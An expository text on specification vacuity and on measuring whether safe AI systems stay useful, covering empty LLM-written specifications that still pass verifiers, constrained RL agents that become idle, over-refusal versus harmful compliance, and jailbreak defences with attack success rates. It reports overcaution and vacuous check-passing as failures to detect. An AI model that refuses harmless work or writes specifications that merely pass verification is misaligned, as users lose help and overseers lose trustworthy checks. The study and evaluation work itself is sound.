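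But the problem returns if the guarantee is only that every request eventually gets a grant, G(r → F g). The controller can wait forever without violating the guarantee at any definite step, while the assumption that requests keep coming fails. GR(1) therefore rules out the trick for safety guarantees but not for liveness guarantees. Adding a deadline fixes this, because "within three steps" is a safety property that the controller would violate while the environment was still waiting. GR(1) also still reports "unrealizable" when no controller can succeed against every environment.

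Before building anything, engineers can also check whether the environment could satisfy the assumptions whatever the controller did. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, require this of the assumptions their method computes. The two assumptions in the example fail the check because the environment cannot satisfy both if the controller never grants anything. Dropping the first assumption solves the problem. The environment can then satisfy the remaining one by making a single request and no more, so the controller has to grant that request, which it can still do by always granting at the next step. Bloem and colleagues consider the check rather strict as a general rule.

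Assumptions can also be too generous to the controller without being breakable. Chatterjee and colleagues discuss a system that must eventually grant every request but must not grant anything in the step after a "cancel" signal. No controller can do this if the environment cancels at every step. Assuming that the environment never cancels makes the task possible, but the resulting system would ignore the cancel signal. A better assumption is that, after each request, there will eventually be a step with a grant or without a cancel signal. They also show that in some cases no single weakest assumption exists, so the engineer has to choose.

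In *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017), Bloem, Chockler, Ebrahimi and Strichman build the vacuity test into synthesis. Their tool strengthens the specification by replacing its parts, and requires the synthesized system to have at least one interesting witness for each strengthened version. For the lift, this excludes the controller that grants rides in turn regardless of requests, because it has no trace on which robot 1 stops getting rides. Requiring only one witness is weak, however, because a controller that served robot 1 properly on one trace and broke the assumptions on all the others could still qualify. Users therefore have to inspect the result and ask for more witnesses if it isn't what they meant.

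### A working checklist

The following checks apply to any formal specification. As an example, take a lift with a service switch that the building's staff control, where a means that the lift is in service:

G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂)

G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂)

G(¬a → (¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂))

1. **Satisfiability.** Ask a tool for a trace that meets the specification and a trace that violates it. If it can't find the first, the requirements contradict each other. If it can't find the second, the specification excludes nothing, like the formula for the car. The lift passes, since one trace has the lift in service and robot 1 asking for and getting it at every step.
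2. **Realizability.** Ask whether some controller can meet the specification whatever the environment does. For the lift, none can, because the staff could switch it off after the first request and never turn it on again. Kress-Gazit and Torfah repair a specification like this one by assuming G F a, that service always resumes. This works if the controller reads the switch before it decides. The engineer should then check that the staff can keep the assumption whatever the controller does, which they can as long as the controller has no way to block the switch.
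3. **Vacuity.** Replace each part of the specification in turn and read the witnesses. If the specification has assumptions, also replace all the guarantees together with "false".
4. **Deliberately broken systems.** Build controllers with known faults and confirm that the specification rejects them. For the lift, these could be a controller that grants nothing, one that serves only robot 1, one that grants both requests at once and one that runs during maintenance. The specification rejects all four. It accepts a fifth, which grants rides in turn without any requests, so the owner has to decide whether empty rides are a fault.
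5. **Known good behaviour.** Collect runs that the owner is happy with and confirm that the specification accepts them. Suppose robot 1 calls the lift, then gets a different job and withdraws the call, and the controller sensibly sends the lift to robot 2. The specification rejects this run if robot 1 never rides later, so it needs an exception for withdrawn calls.

Engineers should repeat the checks after every change. To prevent grants without requests, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest replacing the arrow in G(r₁ → F g₁) with a double arrow, G(r₁ ↔ F g₁). But this version is unrealizable. If robot 1 makes no request at step 0, the formula forbids any later grant to it, so the controller can't answer a request at step 1. A better addition is

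(¬g₁ W r₁) ∧ G(g₁ → X(¬g₁ W r₁)),

which allows no grant before the first request and, after each grant, no further grant until robot 1 asks again.

### Specifications that require nothing

Language models now write many formal specifications, mostly for ordinary programs. Such a specification has a precondition (the assumption), which sets the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition (the guarantee), which sets what must be true of its output. A verifier tries to prove that the program meets its specification, but a postcondition that is always true doesn't restrict the output, so every program meets it.

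*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. They had six language models write specifications for 782 Java methods, using eleven kinds of prompt, and also ran two older tools that don't use language models. The verifier accepted 14,936 of the results, but 22.7% of these had no postcondition. More than half of that group contained only the original program, with no specification at all.

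About a third of the accepted specifications had no postcondition under two families of prompts, compared with 2.6% under another family. In the worst case, all 255 accepted results from one model with one prompt were programs without a specification. Judged by acceptance rate alone, that combination would have appeared to succeed on 38.5% of the tasks.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Verified but Vacuous*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method that generates Python programs through Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They ran ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had a postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the accompanying specification.

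The 1.9% comes from a structural test that looks for such a reference in the program's text. Vempaty and colleagues caution that failing this test does not prove a specification vacuous. A postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" is meaningful but fails if the model writes it out directly instead of referring to a definition. The test also passes a vacuous postcondition if it refers to a definition that is always true. The finding that 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition is firmer. The verifier still proved properties such as termination for these programs, but no general claim about their output. This may be because the example in the prompt had no postcondition either, but the experiment did not test this separately.

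### Assumptions that contradict each other

A specification with a detailed postcondition still requires nothing if no input satisfies its precondition. Houdini, an older tool that Misu and colleagues tested, starts with a large set of candidate clauses and removes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones remain. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input. Houdini had the highest acceptance rates in the study, 94.2% and 66.9% on the two sets of methods, but its specifications were adequate for only 2% and 0% of the tasks.

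Language models make the same mistake in mathematics. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) check theorems that models have translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their vacuity test replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary unknown statement and runs the original proof again. If the proof still works, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other and therefore imply anything. The test is close to replacing a guarantee with "false".

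In one case, the test found an error that every other method in the comparison had missed. The theorem concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integral in one quarter of the complex plane. The source lists them by increasing distance from the origin, but the Lean version assumed they could all be listed by increasing real part. The proof was valid, but the theorem applied to nothing because no such list exists. Some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first.

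Vacuity checks also raise many false alarms. Of the 39 statements they flagged in three other datasets, 18 were defective and 21 were not, according to the datasets' own labels or expert review. Two of the datasets had no finished proofs, so Mei and Douglas could run only simpler checks on them, such as testing whether a trivial proof was enough. The numbers therefore don't show how common contradictory hypotheses are.

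### Specifications that are too weak

Most weak specifications do require something. In the study by Misu and colleagues, the verifier accepted one model's specification of a method that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and leaves all other characters alone. The postcondition required only that a lower-case input produce some upper-case letter, so a method that turned every lower-case letter into Q would satisfy it. It required nothing for other inputs. The precondition was also too strict, because it excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly.

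To detect such faults, Misu and colleagues test each specification on up to five correct input–output pairs, and on wrong outputs made by altering the correct ones. They count it as adequate if it accepts at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejects at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Their figures divide the accepted specifications into four groups:

| Result | Share of accepted specifications |
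|---|---|
| Adequate | 35.6% |
| Accepts most correct outputs but fails to reject enough wrong ones | 29.6% |
| Fails to accept enough correct outputs, or the verifier could not decide | 9.1% |
| Has no postcondition, or comes with a program that the model changed | 25.7% |

The boundaries are approximate. When two experienced programmers judged 100 specifications, the test agreed with them on 67.

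*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used more demanding tests. Models had to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Each specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid or incorrect ones. Many of the cases to reject came from contestants who had tried to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models did so on 21.5% to 25.5%.

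GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if its specifications had been tested only on cases they should accept. Also testing them on cases they should reject lowered its score substantially, because on 18.8% of the problems its specification accepted everything it should but also something it shouldn't. This happened on 7.6% of the problems for Opus and 4.6% for Gemini. These failures would include any empty specification, since it accepts everything, so empty specifications must have been rare for Opus and Gemini.

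Asking a language model to judge the specifications was less reliable than running the tests. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong, it approved 49. Inability to solve the problems explains few of the wrong specifications. In a group of 187 problems for which the model had written a wrong specification, it wrote a correct program for 153.

Weak specifications can also pass a structural test. Vempaty and colleagues built a second system that accepts only programs whose postconditions refer to the specification, but 11.48% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 14.82% failed on another. Weak specifications may be one cause, as may errors in translation or in the tests. On the second set, they examined 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests. Only 40.7% also passed checks on the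 specification itself, including whether its postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. A correct program can therefore have a specification that a faulty program could also meet.

Tests of this kind can help models write better specifications. Misu and colleagues gave three coding agents access to their scores on such tests, then evaluated the resulting specifications on separate tests. The share of tasks for which OpenAI's Codex wrote adequate specifications rose from 60% to 75% on the first set of methods, and from 25% to 41% on a sample of the second. The other two agents improved by 3 to 10 percentage points. But stronger specifications are harder to prove. On the sample from the second set, the share of Claude Code's specifications that passed the verifier fell from 68% to 45%.

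### Which fault is commoner

When a model has to write a real postcondition, it seems to write a weak one more often than a trivial one. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, empty specifications can explain at most 45% of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures, 21% of Gemini's and 16% of Opus's. An empty specification accepts everything, but the other failing specifications did not accept every case they should have, so they were not empty. Misu and colleagues found somewhat more weak specifications (29.6%) than ones without a postcondition (22.7%), although the first figure includes Houdini's contradictory preconditions. With the prompts that rarely produced an empty specification, nearly all the inadequate results were weak or incorrect specifications.

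The reproduction by Vempaty and colleagues is the exception. The example in its prompt had no postcondition, and missing postconditions were by far the most common fault. How often a model writes an empty specification therefore seems to depend largely on what the prompt asks for.

| Fault | Checks that catch it | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | A scan of the text; wrong outputs | The verifier; correct outputs |
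| Contradictory assumptions | Replacing the guarantee or conclusion; valid inputs | The verifier; a language model as judge |
| Weak requirement | Wrong outputs; deliberately broken systems | The verifier; the structural test; the vacuity test |
| Requirement that is too strong | Known good behaviour | Wrong outputs; broken systems |

A scan for missing postconditions takes less than ten milliseconds per program, so it makes sense to run it first. Finding weak requirements takes more work, because someone has to supply wrong outputs that look plausible. For a chatbot that must answer every request, one such output should be a polite refusal of a harmless question. The vacuity test doesn't catch these refusals, because users do make requests and do get replies.

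## Measuring whether a safe AI system is still useful

A chatbot that refuses every request meets any specification that counts every reply as an answer. To detect this, someone has to run the chatbot and count how many users get what they asked for. A proof can't replace this count, because a proof covers only a model of the system and the requirements that somebody wrote down. For most learned agents, nobody has a model accurate enough for a proof.

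A good evaluation reports safety and task performance from the same runs. It also includes a row for an inert system, such as an agent that stands still or a language model that refuses everything. The do-nothing test checks on paper whether inaction can meet a criterion, and this row records the score an inert system gets. Suppose three delivery robots receive 100 orders each.

| Robot | Collisions | Deliveries |
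|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 95 |

The first row shows that a robot can have a collision-free record without any skill. Without that row for comparison, robot A would look the safest. A's record is also weak evidence of how safely it drives, because it made only two trips. Even 100 trips without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

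### How a cost limit can produce an idle agent

Constrained reinforcement learning gives a learning agent a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard, and sets a limit d on the cost. The agent's policy π should

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward and J_c the expected total cost. If standing still harms nobody, an inert policy meets the constraint for any d, and only the reward gives the agent a reason to move.

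Many methods turn the constraint into a penalty by maximising J_r − λJ_c and raising λ for as long as the cost is above the limit. Suppose a delivery gives a reward of 10 and causes 0.5 units of cost on average, because the agent still drives badly. With λ = 10 the trip is worth 5, so the agent makes it. With λ = 30 the trip is worth −5, so the agent does better by staying in the dock, which is worth 0. A careful trip with a cost of 0.1 would still be worth 7, but an agent that has stopped driving never learns to drive carefully. If the limit is zero, λ can only rise, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong point out in *SB-TRPO* (2025), so if it rises too far early in training, it never comes back down.

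Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) show such a trap in a small grid world in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. The agent has to cross an island to reach a goal, and stepping into the water brings a penalty and ends the attempt. After early penalties, the agent rated all states about equally badly. It moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit and rarely reached the goal. A check for motionless agents would miss this failure because the agent moves at every step. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to its inputs, the agent explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

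In most tasks nobody can supply that distance, so Mani and colleagues train a second network to predict, from the agent's own experience, how many steps separate a state from an unsafe one. The agent receives this prediction as an input. They added the prediction to four existing methods on four simulated tasks: turning a pen in a robot hand without dropping it, driving in traffic, reaching a goal past hazards, and pressing buttons in the right order. One of these methods was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep every update within the cost limit.

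| Task | Performance of CPO | With the prediction | Cost of CPO during training | With the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | return of 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 failures | 4,797 |
| Driving | 8.8% success | 47% | total of 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Goal | return of 6.25 | 11.63 | 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 |
| Buttons | return of 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.64 per 100 steps | 1.53 |

Performance and safety improved together on all four tasks, although the driving result varied widely between runs. In the driving task, plain CPO completed fewer than one drive in ten and still had the higher cost. The button task comes closer to showing a system that is safe but useless. The method with the lowest cost there, 1.04 per 100 steps, had a return of −1.01, while the method with the highest return, 3.12, had a cost of 1.53. Results for a parked robot would help to interpret these numbers, though its cost might not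 be zero because the button task has moving objects that could hit it.

### Low cost and low reward in Safety Gymnasium

CPO has a particular weakness when the cost limit is zero. If no policy close to the current one meets the limit, CPO takes the step that reduces the cost most and ignores the reward. Wagner and colleagues give an example that amounts to choosing whether to enter a room where one action earns a reward and another is dangerous. The best policy is to enter and take the rewarding action. But staying outside also reduces the cost, and here CPO never makes the agent more likely to enter than it was at the start. If the agent starts with a 0.5 probability of entering, it never earns more than half of the best possible reward.

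Wagner and colleagues' own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available. Suppose the cost is 20 and the largest available reduction would bring it to 16. With β = 0.75, the update has to bring the cost to 17 or less, and the method chooses the highest-reward update that does so. They prove that, with exact updates in a finite problem and β below 1, the cost converges to the lowest possible value and the reward to the highest value available at that cost. An inert policy can satisfy this guarantee only if no other policy with the same cost has a higher reward. In practice the algorithm uses estimates, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply.

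The SB-TRPO paper compares its method with ten existing ones on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks, with the cost limit of every existing method set to zero. The table gives reward and then cost for five of the methods on four of the tasks. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian uses the penalty described above, and CUP corrects each update to respect the cost limit.

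| Method | Car driving in a circle | Robot reaching a goal | Hopping robot | Swimming robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 0.28 | 2.4 / 18 | 860 / 0.0003 | 49 / 0.87 |
| CPO | 0.96 / 0.98 | −1.5 / 9.3 | 880 / 0 | −3.8 / 0.016 |
| C-TRPO | 0.56 / 3.9 | −2.5 / 8.7 | 4.2 / 0.000008 | −18 / 0.058 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 / 18 | 0.11 / 17 | 160 / 2.1 | 21 / 6.3 |
| CUP | 9.6 / 48 | 7.2 / 110 | 1,400 / 0.43 | 38 / 0.14 |

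Some of these methods became safe by no longer performing the task. C-TRPO's hopping robot had almost no cost, but its reward was 4.2, compared with 860 for SB-TRPO. With the swimming robot, CPO and C-TRPO had the lowest costs in the table but negative rewards, and videos show their robots sometimes moving backwards or staying in place. CPO's hopping robot, however, had no cost and a reward of 880, so the problem depends on the task as well as the method.

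CPO and C-TRPO failed at the goal task without becoming safe. The reward rises as the robot approaches the goal and falls as it moves away, so a parked robot would score about 0. It would also have no safety cost if it started clear of the hazards. Both methods therefore probably did worse than a parked robot on reward and on safety cost. The published table has no row for a parked robot, so a reader could easily mistake the two methods' costs of about 9, half of SB-TRPO's 18, for a sign of caution.

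SB-TRPO earns more reward than a robot that stays still, but about a third of its episodes on this task included a violation, although the aim was to have none. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend additional safeguards when the agent is in use. They also raised the limit for the existing methods from 0 to 15. On the harder tasks, this increased reward modestly and clearly increased violations, so loosening the limit is not an easy way to fix overcaution.

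### Refusing harmless requests and obeying harmful ones

For language models, two rates serve as measures of performance and safety. Over-refusal is the probability that a model refuses a harmless prompt, and harmful compliance is the probability that it answers a harmful one unsafely. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both for 21 open-weight models, using other language models as judges. The table lists a model that refuses everything, followed by five of the paper's results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that test for over-refusal.

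| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts a model refused, ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, though the paper's more detailed table lists 22 models and a minimum of 0.04%. Airavata had the highest rate but still complied with 11.70% of the harmful prompts, so frequent refusals did not make it safe. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely made either error, which shows that a model can be safe on this test without refusing many harmless prompts.

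Across the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, but this result depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without that model, the correlation calculated from the detailed results is about −0.38, so the models that refused more tended to comply with fewer harmful requests. Even that figure is uncertain, because there are so few models. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore go too far when they conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about how easily it can be misused. A safer conclusion is that the refusal rate is a poor substitute for measuring harmful compliance.

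Harmful compliance is also harder to measure than over-refusal. Two judge models agreed almost perfectly about which models over-refuse (a correlation of 0.990) but much less about harmful compliance (0.356). They disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. The audit covers older open-weight models, so its figures don't describe today's leading systems.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a comparison can miss if it leaves out over-refusal. The paper compares two ways of defending Qwen3-8B against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Both methods disturb the model's internal activations during training and teach it to behave well anyway. Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses 4,947 harmful prompts with refusals as the correct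 answers. Latent personality alignment (LPA) trains the model to disagree with 66 statements about personality, such as "I insult people".

The two defended models had similarly low rates of successful attacks. On an over-refusal test of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the undefended model refused 53%, the LPA model 66% and the LAT model 99%. Yet Merzouk and colleagues had chosen versions of both defended models whose scores on general knowledge, arithmetic and factual questions had not yet dropped. Those questions sound harmless, so even a model that refuses everything sensitive still answers them, and only the over-refusal test revealed how much the LAT model refused.

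### What risky-looking prompts leave out

Over-refusal tests use harmless prompts chosen because they look risky, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. This makes the tests good at finding mistaken refusals, but their refusal rates don't apply to ordinary use. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts but only 0.62% of the prompts in BOLD, a set based on Wikipedia.

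In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defences on six models, using 1,000 safe queries from real users and 200 safe prompts from XSTest, a test that uses alarming words in innocent questions. Over-refusal was consistently worse on XSTest than on the real queries. The strongest defence, Self-Defend, cut Gemma-2-9B's acceptance of unsafe prompts from 11% to 0%, but the model then refused more than half of the safe XSTest prompts. At the other extreme, a defence that rewords each prompt before answering rarely refused safe prompts, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance of unsafe ones from 7.5% to 31.5%.

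How much over-refusal matters depends on who uses the system. Suppose 2% of harmless requests sound risky and the models refuse none of the others. At their refusal rates for risky-sounding requests, the LPA model would refuse 1.3% of all harmless requests and the LAT model 2.0%, a difference that many owners wouldn't notice. If half of a security engineer's harmless requests sound risky, the figures would be 33% and 50%. An evaluation should therefore include a sample of real requests, broken down by type of user, as well as the difficult prompts.

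Refusal tests also don't measure the quality of answers. A vague paragraph that avoids the question may count as an answer, so the measured rate of over-refusal can fall even if the model is no more helpful. Detecting this requires checking whether the reply solved the user's problem.

### Barrier filters on generated text

The kind of filter that keeps a robot away from a pillar can also act on a language model. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes hidden states, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, present a filter called BarrierSteer that works in three steps:

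1. Collect hidden states from safe and harmful replies.
2. Train a small network b so that b(h) ≥ 0 for safe hidden states h and b(h) < 0 for harmful ones.
3. While the model writes, check each new hidden state. If it is on the harmful side, replace the latest change in the hidden state with the nearest change u that satisfies ∇b(h) · u + αb(h) ≥ 0.

α sets how strongly the correction steers. If b(h) = −2 and α = 0.01, the correction must raise b at a rate of at least 0.02 per token. With α = 1, the rate must be at least 2, which brings the state back to the edge of the safe region in roughly one step.

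Tran and colleagues prove that a hidden state inside the learned safe region stays there, and that one outside it moves back exponentially. The proof assumes a simplified model of how hidden states change from one token to the next. They point out that the result helps only if the network b has learned what people mean by "safe", and that it applies to the hidden states, not the text. In their tests on Gemma-2-9B, the filter reduced the success rate of nine standard attacks from 19.5% to 0%, but an attack that adapts to the defended model still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 70% without the filter.

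The main results also cover usefulness, measured by how often the model refuses harmless XSTest prompts and by its scores on general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). A model that sent only empty replies would fail MMLU and GSM8K if the tester scored written answers. Some testers instead compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, and a model that refuses everything in conversation could still score well by that method.

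At BarrierSteer's recommended strength of 0.01, three of the four models lost less than two percentage points on either test. The fourth, Qwen2-1.5B, kept its knowledge score, but its mathematics score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Three other steering methods caused almost the same drop, as did BarrierSteer at a tenth of that strength, so something in the shared set-up may be responsible. The drop still contradicts the paper's general claim that the filter preserves mathematical performance.

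These tests don't measure how useful the replies are after the filter has changed them. An attack counts as a failure if a classifier finds the reply harmless, even if the reply is bland or garbled. A fuller evaluation would ask readers to compare steered and unsteered replies to harmless prompts that trigger the filter.

A baseline also has to come from the same experiment as the defended model. Tran and colleagues report that Gemma-2-9B without any defence refuses 28% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas report 4.9% for a model and test with the same names. Differences in prompts, settings or judges could explain the gap, so it is meaningless to compare a defended model from one paper with an undefended model from the other.

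Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control*, add a margin. Let h be the toxicity threshold minus the toxicity score of the latest token. An ordinary barrier filter keeps h at or above 0, so the text may stay just below the threshold indefinitely. Their filter uses a function such as

V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h falls towards a chosen margin ε. They also choose a target h_c above ε, and the filter has to satisfy

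dV/dt ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h_c)),

where β sets how fast the system returns to the target. For suitable starting states, this guarantees that h never falls below the smaller of h(0) and h_c. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, ε is 0.05, h_c is 0.2 and the text starts with a toxicity of 0.4, so h(0) = 0.1. The toxicity then never exceeds 0.4, and the filter pushes it down towards 0.3. The margin also absorbs errors in the score. If the filter has to use an approximate score that may be wrong by 0.02, a margin of 0.05 still leaves 0.03.

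The guarantee holds for an idealised transformer in which depth is treated as continuous time and the filter continuously adjusts the representation of the first token. Singh and colleagues write that it is "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM". In simulations on a small transformer, the filter increased the distance from the toxicity threshold, but a transformer that only repeated one harmless word would also be far from the threshold. The theorem sets no condition on text quality, so a test should also measure whether the filtered text is fluent and answers the prompt.

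### Reading a safety–usefulness plot

A plot of usefulness against safety shows each system as a point. For BarrierSteer on Qwen2-1.5B, the horizontal axis could show the share of adaptive attacks that fail, and the vertical axis the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answers. An ideal system would be in the top right corner, and a model that refuses everything would be in the bottom right.

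A useful baseline for judging a defence is the line from the undefended model to a model that refuses everything. Refusing a random share of all prompts can reach any point on this line. For example, refusing 60% of them would cut the success rate of attacks from 62% to 25%, and the share of harmless prompts answered from 72% to 29%. A defence is worth having only if it lies above the line, which means it answers more harmless prompts than random refusal would at the same level of safety. The last column of the table gives the height of the line at each level of safety.

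| System | Attacks that fail | Harmless prompts answered | Answered with random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38% | 72% | 72% |
| BarrierSteer, α = 0.01 | 75% | 71% | 29% |
| BarrierSteer, α = 0.1 | 87% | 40% | 15% |
| BarrierSteer, α = 1 | 97% | 23% | 3% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |

BarrierSteer is above the line at every strength, so it distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. The first setting raises safety by 37 points and lowers usefulness by about 2. Raising α to 0.1 adds another 12 points of safety but lowers usefulness by a further 31. At α = 1, the knowledge score also drops from 55.7% to 37.8%, on a test where guessing gives 25%. These are averages over runs that differed considerably, especially at α = 0.1. ReFT-r1, a method in the same comparison that applies one learned correction to hidden states, is below the line. It stops 51% of the adaptive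 attacks and answers 23% of the harmless prompts, whereas random refusals with the same safety would answer 57%.

Researchers often highlight the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. In the table above, the inert model, which refuses everything, is on this frontier because no other system stops every attack. An owner should therefore set a minimum for usefulness before seeing the results and choose the safest system that meets it. If the minimum is answering 65% of harmless prompts, the safest system that qualifies is BarrierSteer with α = 0.01.

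Results from a single safety setting can also mislead, because almost any method looks safer when its designer makes it more cautious. Mani and colleagues avoid this by running each method with several safety settings and plotting total cost during training against final return. Failures and returns both fall as safety gets more weight, and their addition improves results across the whole range of settings.

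### Why one combined score can hide an inert system

Suppose a test contains 900 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and scores a model by its share of correct decisions. A model that refuses everything would score 90%. With the error rates that Al Hasan and Biswas measured, Airavata would score 85% and DeepSeek-R1-7B 73%, both below the always-refusing model. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same models would rank in reverse order, with DeepSeek-R1-7B at 85%, Airavata at 74% and the always-refusing model at 50%.

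A score that combines reward and safety can improve when an agent becomes less safe. Wagner and colleagues report a "safe reward", the average reward after setting the reward of every episode with a violation to zero. This penalizes violations only if the agent's rewards are positive. An agent that earns −2 in every episode scores −2 if it is always safe and −1 if half its episodes contain a violation. Wagner and colleagues publish the probability of a safe episode beside the score, which lets readers notice this problem.

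An owner can score a language model on the share of harmless prompts it answers and the share of harmful prompts to which it gives no unsafe answer. If the owner needs a single number, the lower of these two rates is a better choice than the average, because it gives 0 to a model that refuses everything, however many harmful prompts the test contains. Airavata would score 59% and DeepSeek-R1-7B 70%, but only the separate rates show that Airavata needs to refuse less and DeepSeek-R1-7B needs to refuse more.
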